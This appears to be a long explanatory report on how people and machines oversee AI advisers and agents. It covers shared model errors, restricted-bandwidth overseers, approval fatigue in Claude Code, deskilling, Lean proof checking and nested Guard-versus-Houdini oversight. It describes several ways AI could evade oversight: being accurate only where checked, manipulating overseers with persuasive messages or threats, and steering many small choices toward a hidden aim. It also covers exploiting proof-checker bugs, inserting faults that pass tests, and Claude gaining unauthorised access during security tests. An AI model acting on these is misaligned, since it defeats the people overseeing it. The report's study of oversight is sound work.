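Choosing advisers from different model families sounds like a sensible remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it hardly matters. If two advisers each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they will both accept a share of

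p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each adviser accepts 20 per cent of false claims (*p*) and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both will accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26, about the reduction one comparison found from using different families, lowers this to 8.2 per cent. Halving *p* instead, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 4.2 per cent. A person who can consult two advisers should therefore usually look for accurate ones before different ones.

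Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no expertise. For example, a person can ask each model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error, which even someone who knew no arithmetic could detect. The check misses cases in which both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

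Agreement between advisers is worth more when they use different evidence. Goldman says a second expert adds support by running a separate experiment, or by examining the first expert's reasons in a way that could have led to rejecting them. An engineer can do something similar by having one agent read the payment code while another compares real payments with the bank's records. Those records come from a separate source even if both agents come from the same developer.

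### Credentials and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who give the answers the examiners think are correct. An AI model's credentials are mostly its test scores, and another model marks some of those tests. Kim and colleagues found that a model that marks by its own answers overrates weaker models, because it accepts mistakes it shares with them, and underrates stronger ones, because it rejects their correct answers to questions it got wrong. This kind of marking is therefore least reliable when the adviser is stronger than its examiner.

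A track record doesn't have this problem, and Goldman thinks it may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something about eclipses. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is unlikely to explain a success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor finds the one medicine among tens of thousands that cures a patient.

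AI advisers can build a track record quickly because they can answer so many questions. An adviser that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 answers right in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that the adviser's error rate is below 1 per cent, as long as the next question is of the same kind and the adviser treats it the same way.

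A person can't safely assume either condition if nobody can check the next answer. Suppose a model has an excellent record in mathematics and programming, and a city asks it whether to merge two hospitals. It would take years to find out whether the advice was good. Some of the model's skill, such as finding mistakes in a budget, probably carries over. But developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its answers, while they may have trained it to give advice about hospitals by rewarding answers that raters found convincing. If the model has aims of its own, it also has a reason to be accurate only where someone will check.

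The city can check part of the question by asking the model for intermediate predictions. If the model predicts that waiting times will fall within six months of a merger, the city can merge one department first and see whether they do. This gives the city a record of the model's accuracy on a question much closer to the one it cares about, though not on whether the merger is a good idea overall.

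### An overseer who reads almost nothing

A person has to listen to the adviser to use most of this evidence, and an adviser able to manipulate people could exploit that. Paul Christiano's work on amplification, in which an overseer passes subquestions to many assistants, includes a way to limit this danger by restricting what the overseer reads. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever seems relevant, while a low-bandwidth overseer sees only a small fixed set of messages and passes anything longer to other overseers without looking at it.

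Christiano worries that some message, such as a clever but misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn a conscientious overseer against the job. Adding overseers protects against one of them having a bad day, but if an argument persuades one person to sabotage the work, it will persuade ten copies of that person too. A corrupted overseer could also pass the argument on.

Christiano guesses that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe, but he doesn't know where between them the danger starts. Picking one message from the smaller set takes log₂ 10⁸, or about 27 bits. Picking one from the larger set takes about 100 bits, which is only enough for about seven words. At 10 bits a second, a person would need less than three seconds to take in a message from the smaller set and ten seconds for one from the larger.

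The difference is much greater for anyone who wants to test every message in advance. A tester who tries one every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, can test about 200,000 a year. Testing 10⁸ messages would take about 500 person-years, which a large company could afford, while testing 10³⁰ would take 5 × 10²⁴ person-years. Testers could save time by concentrating on the messages most likely to be dangerous, but they might still miss one that does harm only in a particular situation.

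The scheme also needs a way to break large questions into such small pieces. Christiano's example is the subquestion "When did it happen?" Whoever answers it can't tell whether it came from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. By his rough calculation, if each question splits into 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original for the pieces to keep getting simpler. He expects someone to find a better definition of simplicity than his.

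Questions that seem harmless on their own can lead to harm when their answers are combined. One overseer might ask what the user's values are, and another might ask which action is best according to those values. If the first answer is slightly wrong, the group will end up choosing the action that best serves the wrong values.

The main drawback is that low-bandwidth overseers may be too weak. Wei Dai objected that, because they never see a whole task, people would have to spell out in tiny steps the reasoning they normally do without thinking. If an AI system trained without these limits does better work, developers will be tempted to use it instead. One researcher who otherwise supports amplification thinks this is likely, and would rather filter out strange messages and then let overseers read more. But a filter can only stop messages it recognises as dangerous, and nobody has yet seen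 the ones that matter most.

Christiano replies, as he did about translators, that the group can learn to use outside knowledge safely. He acknowledges that it is an open question whether such a group could do everything a less restricted system can.

### Choosing from a short list

People can also restrict the answers an AI adviser may give. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and a colleague proposed a question-answering system that must pick its answer from a list that people have written. If a city gives the system 16 designs for a bridge, the answer carries four bits and has no room for flattery, threats or a misleading argument. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a forecast given as a whole percentage carries less than seven. The city can later compare the forecast with what happened.

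The system can still lie by choosing the worst bridge. The city can guard against this by listing only designs it would accept, but then its engineers have to examine all 16 beforehand. They also get no explanation of the choice, which protects them from misleading arguments but prevents them from learning from good ones. Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, they have to rely mainly on the system's track record.

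Small choices also add up, and 25 of them from lists of 16 carry 100 bits, as many as Christiano's unsafe set. They are probably less dangerous than 100 bits of free text, since people wrote all the options. But a system that pursued one aim through all 25 could steer the project in a direction that no single choice would reveal. Developers could try to prevent this by training the system to optimize only its answer to the current question, or by giving each question to a separate copy with no access to the others. However, copies of one model may have the same aim and could make compatible choices without communicating.

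Armstrong and his colleague also proposed a design that allows longer answers. The system earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an automatic process later compares that answer with what happened. Influencing readers therefore can't increase its reward, and since any answer might go unread, it has an incentive to be accurate every time. The design suits questions such as next month's electricity demand, which will have a known answer that doesn't depend on anyone reading the forecast. It doesn't suit questions such as which bridge a city should build, because nobody could score advice that no one followed. Having the system choose from a list works for that question, but only if someone has already thought of a good bridge to put on the list.

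## How well do people supervise machines in practice?

Unlike a city that carefully picks one bridge from a list of 16, most people who supervise machines make small decisions all day, often while busy with something else, and the machine is nearly always right. Psychologists have studied such work since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force worried that tired radar operators were missing submarines.

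One problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automatic system even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simple flight simulation. Some had only gauges, which were always right, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Those with the aid responded to only 59 per cent when it failed to point the events out. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, most students followed the aid.

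### The operator gets the leftovers

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why better machines can make a supervisor's job harder. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and has to take over when something unusual happens.

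By then the operator is out of practice. Experienced operators change a setting with a few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, so it swings above and below the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may overcorrect like a beginner, and they take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. They can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

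People who take over from a machine also have to work out what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Nobody gets that time in an emergency. An engineer has the same difficulty when an AI agent works alone for three hours and then reports that it is stuck.

Pilots have had to take over from the autopilot with little warning. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the pilots, who had hardly practised flying by hand at that height, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. Autopilots have helped to make flying much safer, and French investigators recommended more practice at manual flying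 rather than giving them up.

Even motivated people find it hard to watch for rare faults. According to Bainbridge, nobody can pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can detect faults instead, but someone then has to notice if an alarm stops working.

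Companies often install an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator can't follow the decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. That may be enough when a bad result is easy to recognise, but bad results are often hard to recognise.

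### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and that people who had to approve many in a row stopped paying close attention, a problem called approval fatigue.

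A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous one. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm.

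Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic check that Anthropic was testing blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. If testers' misses were independent, about 15 testers would have to review each command to match that rate.

The study's result is less general than it looks. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve", and people might take more care with a database their own company depends on. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it was testing a product meant to replace it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes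 changes to working systems.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show it, and the testers who got past 50 requests may have clicked fastest throughout. But older research on attention gives reason to expect some fall.

Evidence from real projects is weaker but points the same way. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those that relied on manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the automatic check. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Users may also never have reviewed some of the harmful actions, because many had written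 rules that approved whole classes of command in advance. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions but rejected 39 per cent of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. By the formula for yes-or-no answers, a decision on an action carries about 0.19 bits and a decision on a plan about 0.96, about five times as much. Users evidently read the plans and had opinions about them. But users may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans they missed.

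### Approving more and interrupting more

Users can supervise an agent by approving each step, or by watching it work and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that people move towards the second method as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

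Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but do it differently. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step can refuse one and so rarely needs to interrupt. But the increase in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance. About a third of them gave the agent missing technical information or a correction. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because they already had enough help. We also can't tell from the data how often users should have interrupted but didn't. And even at the start, people who reach 750 sessions probably differed from those who gave up after ten.

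Anthropic's internal results are more encouraging. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Success would probably not have risen if people had merely become careless. Better models could account for both changes.

Agents can also direct people's attention by asking questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. People can use such questions to see where to look, which saves them a lot of reading. This works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, so an agent that has confidently misunderstood the task won't stop to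 ask.

### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

An overseer who corrects a machine's mistakes and accepts its good decisions should get better results than either the overseer or the machine would alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding standard for oversight. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Recchia and colleagues point out that this shortfall disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

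*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature on generative AI, choose the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so a typical person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain, but they found much the same pattern in 2024 with older systems and almost entirely different studies.

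The 2024 analysis describes an experiment that suggests a reason. People did three tasks with the help of AI, and these are the percentages of correct answers in two of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews and at knowing when to trust the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. They were good at identifying birds and could tell when the AI had made a mistake. The same pattern appeared across the 2024 studies. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, people will more often be poor at judging when to trust them, as they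 were with the hotel reviews.

That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a person will improve a strong system's everyday decisions. It is less serious for safety, because these experiments mostly measured average performance. An overseer who wrongly overrules ten good decisions about the colour of a button and stops one deletion of customer records lowers the average, but may still be worth employing. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may need to be involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons even when the machine would score higher alone.

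### Can a company afford the checking?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the shortage of human checking will limit how much an economy can gain from AI. Their model compares two costs for every task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to check = expert's wage × time until the truth is known / expert's experience

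Suppose an expert earns £100 an hour and has five units of experience. If it takes ten hours to find out whether a result was right, checking costs £100 × 10/5 = £200. If it takes 1,000 hours, checking costs £20,000, even if the expert spends only an afternoon on it, because the expert remains responsible for any undiscovered error all that time. If computing power then grows a hundredfold, the cost of automating both tasks falls by 99 per cent, but the cost of checking them stays the same.

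A company that will pay at most £1,000 for checking can check the first task but not the second. It may still use agents for both, because it keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that agents can do cheaply but that are too expensive to check. Using more experienced experts doesn't necessarily lower the cost of checking. In the formula, someone who checks twice as fast but earns three times as much raises it.

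The model measures the danger by a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can be zero even when some of the agents' work goes unchecked, because the tasks agents can do may not be the ones people can check. For example, if agents can cheaply do 60 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 60 per cent, but only 40 per cent of all tasks are in both groups, a third of what the agents can do goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues calculate this overlap separately, and it is probably a better measure of the danger.

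The claim that human checking can't keep up is partly true by definition. Once someone turns a check into a measurement, such as a test that a program must pass, it counts as machine work in the model. Human checking then includes only what nobody has yet found a way to automate. The important practical question is how much that is, and it can't be answered from the formulas.

People can also oversee more work without reading more of it by checking a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen actions contain no faults, that is good evidence that the fault rate is below 1 per cent, whether the agents took ten thousand actions or ten million. At half a minute each, checking them takes two and a half hours. This works only if the person checking can recognise a fault. Someone who catches only 13.6 per cent of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, and finds none in the sample can rule out only a fault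 rate above about 7 per cent. A sample of 300 will also almost certainly miss a single disastrous action among a million.

A small trial, such as merging one hospital department first, can shorten the time it takes to learn the truth. Catalini and colleagues accept that checking can improve. They recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read, and simulated practice to train experts faster. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system falls back on a safe, simple method when oversight weakens. Bainbridge warned against machines that degrade gracefully, because people struggle to notice a gradual failure, and wanted machines to fail obviously. A system could satisfy both recommendations by switching to the safe method and sounding an alarm.

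So checking can grow much faster than the number of people who do it, at least when faults are easy to recognise and frequent enough to appear in a sample. Catalini and colleagues' argument is strongest for rare errors with slow consequences, where an automatic check may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks.

### Does reliance weaken the overseer?

Everything so far takes the overseer's skill as given. Bainbridge feared that the operators of the 1980s were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never acquire them. Catalini and colleagues predict a similar problem in office work. Beginners become experts by doing routine tasks, so a company that gives those tasks to AI agents will eventually have nobody who can check the agents' work. They cite a study that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans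 aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This suggests that there are fewer beginners in those occupations, but it doesn't yet show that experts are becoming less skilled.

The best-known evidence about people who already have a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors' own detection changed after they started using such a system. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

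Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. That is six fewer patients per hundred, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way. It treats the result as an early signal, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and differences in patients or season may have affected the result. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in total compared with 795. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without it three months earlier. Since such systems usually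 increase detection, something else had probably changed too. Loss of skill may explain part of the fall, but the study can't show how much.

Researchers can run a cleaner test with people who are learning something new. In 2023 Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues reported a trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 worked on 45 programming tasks. Half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned descriptions into code. After each task, everyone modified a program by hand. The Codex group completed 15% more tasks and did no worse at the modifications. In a test without Codex a week later, they did slightly better than the others, but the difference could easily have been chance.

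A trial with adults found the opposite. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to write code with a library they had never used (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. That half finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a quiz straight afterwards, taken without AI, the group that had used the assistant scored 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is a large part of an overseer's work.

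Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65 per cent or more. Those who left most of the writing or error-fixing to it averaged less than 40 per cent. But these groups had two to seven people each, and the more curious people might have scored well anyway. The quiz also tested people after about an hour with a chat assistant, so the results may not apply to people who have worked with agents for a year.

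The two trials' results may differ because the younger learners had to change a program themselves after every task, so they still got some practice when they used Codex. Bainbridge suggested something similar for plant operators. They could control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if their managers rejected that idea, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems. She also observed that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

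Not every skill is worth preserving. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people can't rely on adapting to agents as they did to search engines. It says that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for adaptation alone to be enough. The experienced Claude Code users who switched from approving to interrupting did adapt, at least in their habits. The greater danger is that people will lose the skills they need to judge the machine. For example, a doctor who no longer recognises an adenoma can't tell when the AI has missed one.

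Inattentive overseers could also make the machines worse. Developers may count a user's approval as a sign of success and use it in training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that this training would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even easier.

### Where people's attention did most good

The programmers in the February data devoted more of their limited attention to interruptions as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

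People got better results from an AI agent when they understood the subject. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with intermediate or greater knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices still succeeded 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. The subject could be something other than programming. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations succeeded 29 per cent of the time and software professionals 34 per cent. Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can tell the agent exactly which rules the accounts must follow, and notices the unusual month-end case it gets wrong.

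These figures probably exaggerate the effect of knowledge. A model judged both the users' expertise and the outcome from the same transcripts, and it counted catching the agent's mistakes as a sign of expertise. Still, the result agrees with the one from the bird pictures, where people who knew the subject could tell when to overrule the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task than when they didn't divide it. Only three of the 106 experiments reviewed in 2024 had fixed such a division in advance. In nearly all the others, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision, which is how most approval requests work. The 2026 finding is a correlation, and the tasks researchers chose to divide may have been easier to do well.

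For decisions that people must approve, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests having them record their own view before they see the agent's. It also suggests planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and giving them a break or a different task when they miss one. Bainbridge opposed making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid this loss of trust if reviewers know that some of the errors they see are tests, though every test takes time away from real work.

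Reviewers can save much more time by looking only at actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's February data, which also covered agents that other companies had built on its models, about 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. Reviewing only those would reduce the 18,000 proposals an hour from 50 busy agents to 144. A person who can judge 120 an hour could almost keep up, provided that software reliably picked out the irreversible ones. But that person would reach the fiftieth request in 25 minutes, and after 50 requests Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20. The company would need several reviewers taking turns, or agents that had to ask much less often.

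## Can the checking itself be handed to machines?

A company whose reviewers can't keep up with its AI agents could let software do the reviewing. People need to trust that software very little if it applies fixed rules that anyone can rerun, but a great deal if it is another AI system using its own judgement.

Mathematicians recently relied on software to check a proof that nobody could have read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after months of work with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a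 day. Alpöge published the proof only as computer code, about 17 million lines long. By the next day others had confirmed that it was correct.

### How a program checks a proof

The code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which has to check every proof, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The kernel contains a few rules of logic and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of those rules. Suppose a proof has established that every even number can be divided by 2, and that 10 is even. The kernel will accept the conclusion that 10 can be divided by 2, but not that 11 can.

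This kind of checking requires no insight, and a wrong step in a proof fails whether it comes from a careless student or an AI system trying to deceive people.

The difficulty used to be writing proofs in enough detail for a machine to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that a formal proof about the densest way to pack spheres took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

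Eight days before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers for Alpöge's:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
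2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? An author could make a theorem trivial by quietly changing a definition. Two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a clean copy of the statement and found that they matched.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Lean's kernel and several other checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, all accepted it.

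Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland reports that one independent checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three. He also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom check matters because anyone can "prove" a statement by adding it as an axiom.

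### What people still have to read

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up one line: for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. An expert who wants to know what Alpöge proved has to read that line and the definitions it depends on, but can ignore the other 17 million lines.

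Even a one-line formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but someone would soon notice the mistake because no valid proof exists. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed.

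Other statements are much longer. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most exotic definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

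People may also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw it beside a paper could easily think so.

An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The formal theorem is still proved, but people who study the written proof are reading an argument that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, although in a particular case someone can ask the author.

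Engineers can use formal proofs for software too, but stating what they want the software to do is harder. Suppose they prove that a payment program never pays the same invoice twice, where two invoices count as the same if they have the same number. If a supplier sends one bill under two numbers, the program can pay it twice without contradicting the proof.

Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has checked it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true of most people who believe it, just as a heart patient relies on the cardiologist. Unlike a cardiologist's training, though, the check can be rerun by anyone with a big enough computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

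### A false proof that two checkers accepted

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you will always reach 1. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted it because of a different bug.

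De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* how both checkers could fail together. The disproof's error was in a place that Lean's kernel didn't inspect, and it took a form that the old nanoda accepted. If two checkers each made random errors on one proof in a million, both would be wrong about one in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply when someone who knows both checkers' weaknesses can design a proof to exploit them. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

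Developers had already corrected nanoda and had a fix for Lean an hour after the report. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

### Software tests

Most software has no proof that it is correct. Engineers check it with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for a payment system might refund £20 of a £50 purchase and check that £30 remains. Once someone has written the test, a machine can run it after every change to the program with almost no human effort.

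Tests can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A function that takes two ordinary 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. Engineers therefore test the cases they think are most likely to fail. This catches many honest mistakes, but a saboteur can put a fault somewhere else. In an experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer to an input the model had chosen.

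A test can also specify the wrong thing. Suppose a test for a sorting program checks only that each item in the result is at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. The engineer can also require the result to contain the same items as the input, but has to think of that requirement first.

If an agent writes both the program and the tests, it can put the same misunderstanding in both. For example, if it wrongly treats delivery charges as non-refundable, the program will leave them out of refunds and the tests will still pass. An overseer with little time could describe a few important cases before the agent starts and later check that the tests include them.

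### AI systems that review AI systems

Engineers can't write a test for every way an agent might go beyond what its user wanted. Deciding whether it has done so takes judgement, and developers increasingly delegate that judgement to other AI systems. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, uses Anthropic's AI classifiers to decide whether a command can run.

AI reviewers can handle far more material than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At three minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would have needed about 230 years to review them.

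Claude found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. This doesn't establish that there were no other equally serious incidents, because a reviewer that catches only three-quarters of them still has a 32 per cent chance of catching all four known ones. Claude also saw only what the first scan had flagged. An earlier search by an AI agent had overlooked a whole set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

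### Nested oversight

Claude was reviewing models broadly like itself. It would be harder to oversee a system much more capable than any reviewer people trust. One proposal is nested oversight, in which people start with a weaker AI system they trust and have it supervise a somewhat stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger system to supervise one stronger still, and so on. This way, no overseer has to supervise a system far more capable than itself.

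Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system called Houdini that tries to get past it. They score both with Elo ratings, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues compare these with the model's general ability, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expect a model's rating to stay at the bottom while it is too weak to understand the game, then rise steadily with general ability until the model plays as well as anyone can.

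The table gives the paper's estimates, for four games, of how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first trusted one in general ability, with the best number of steps between them.

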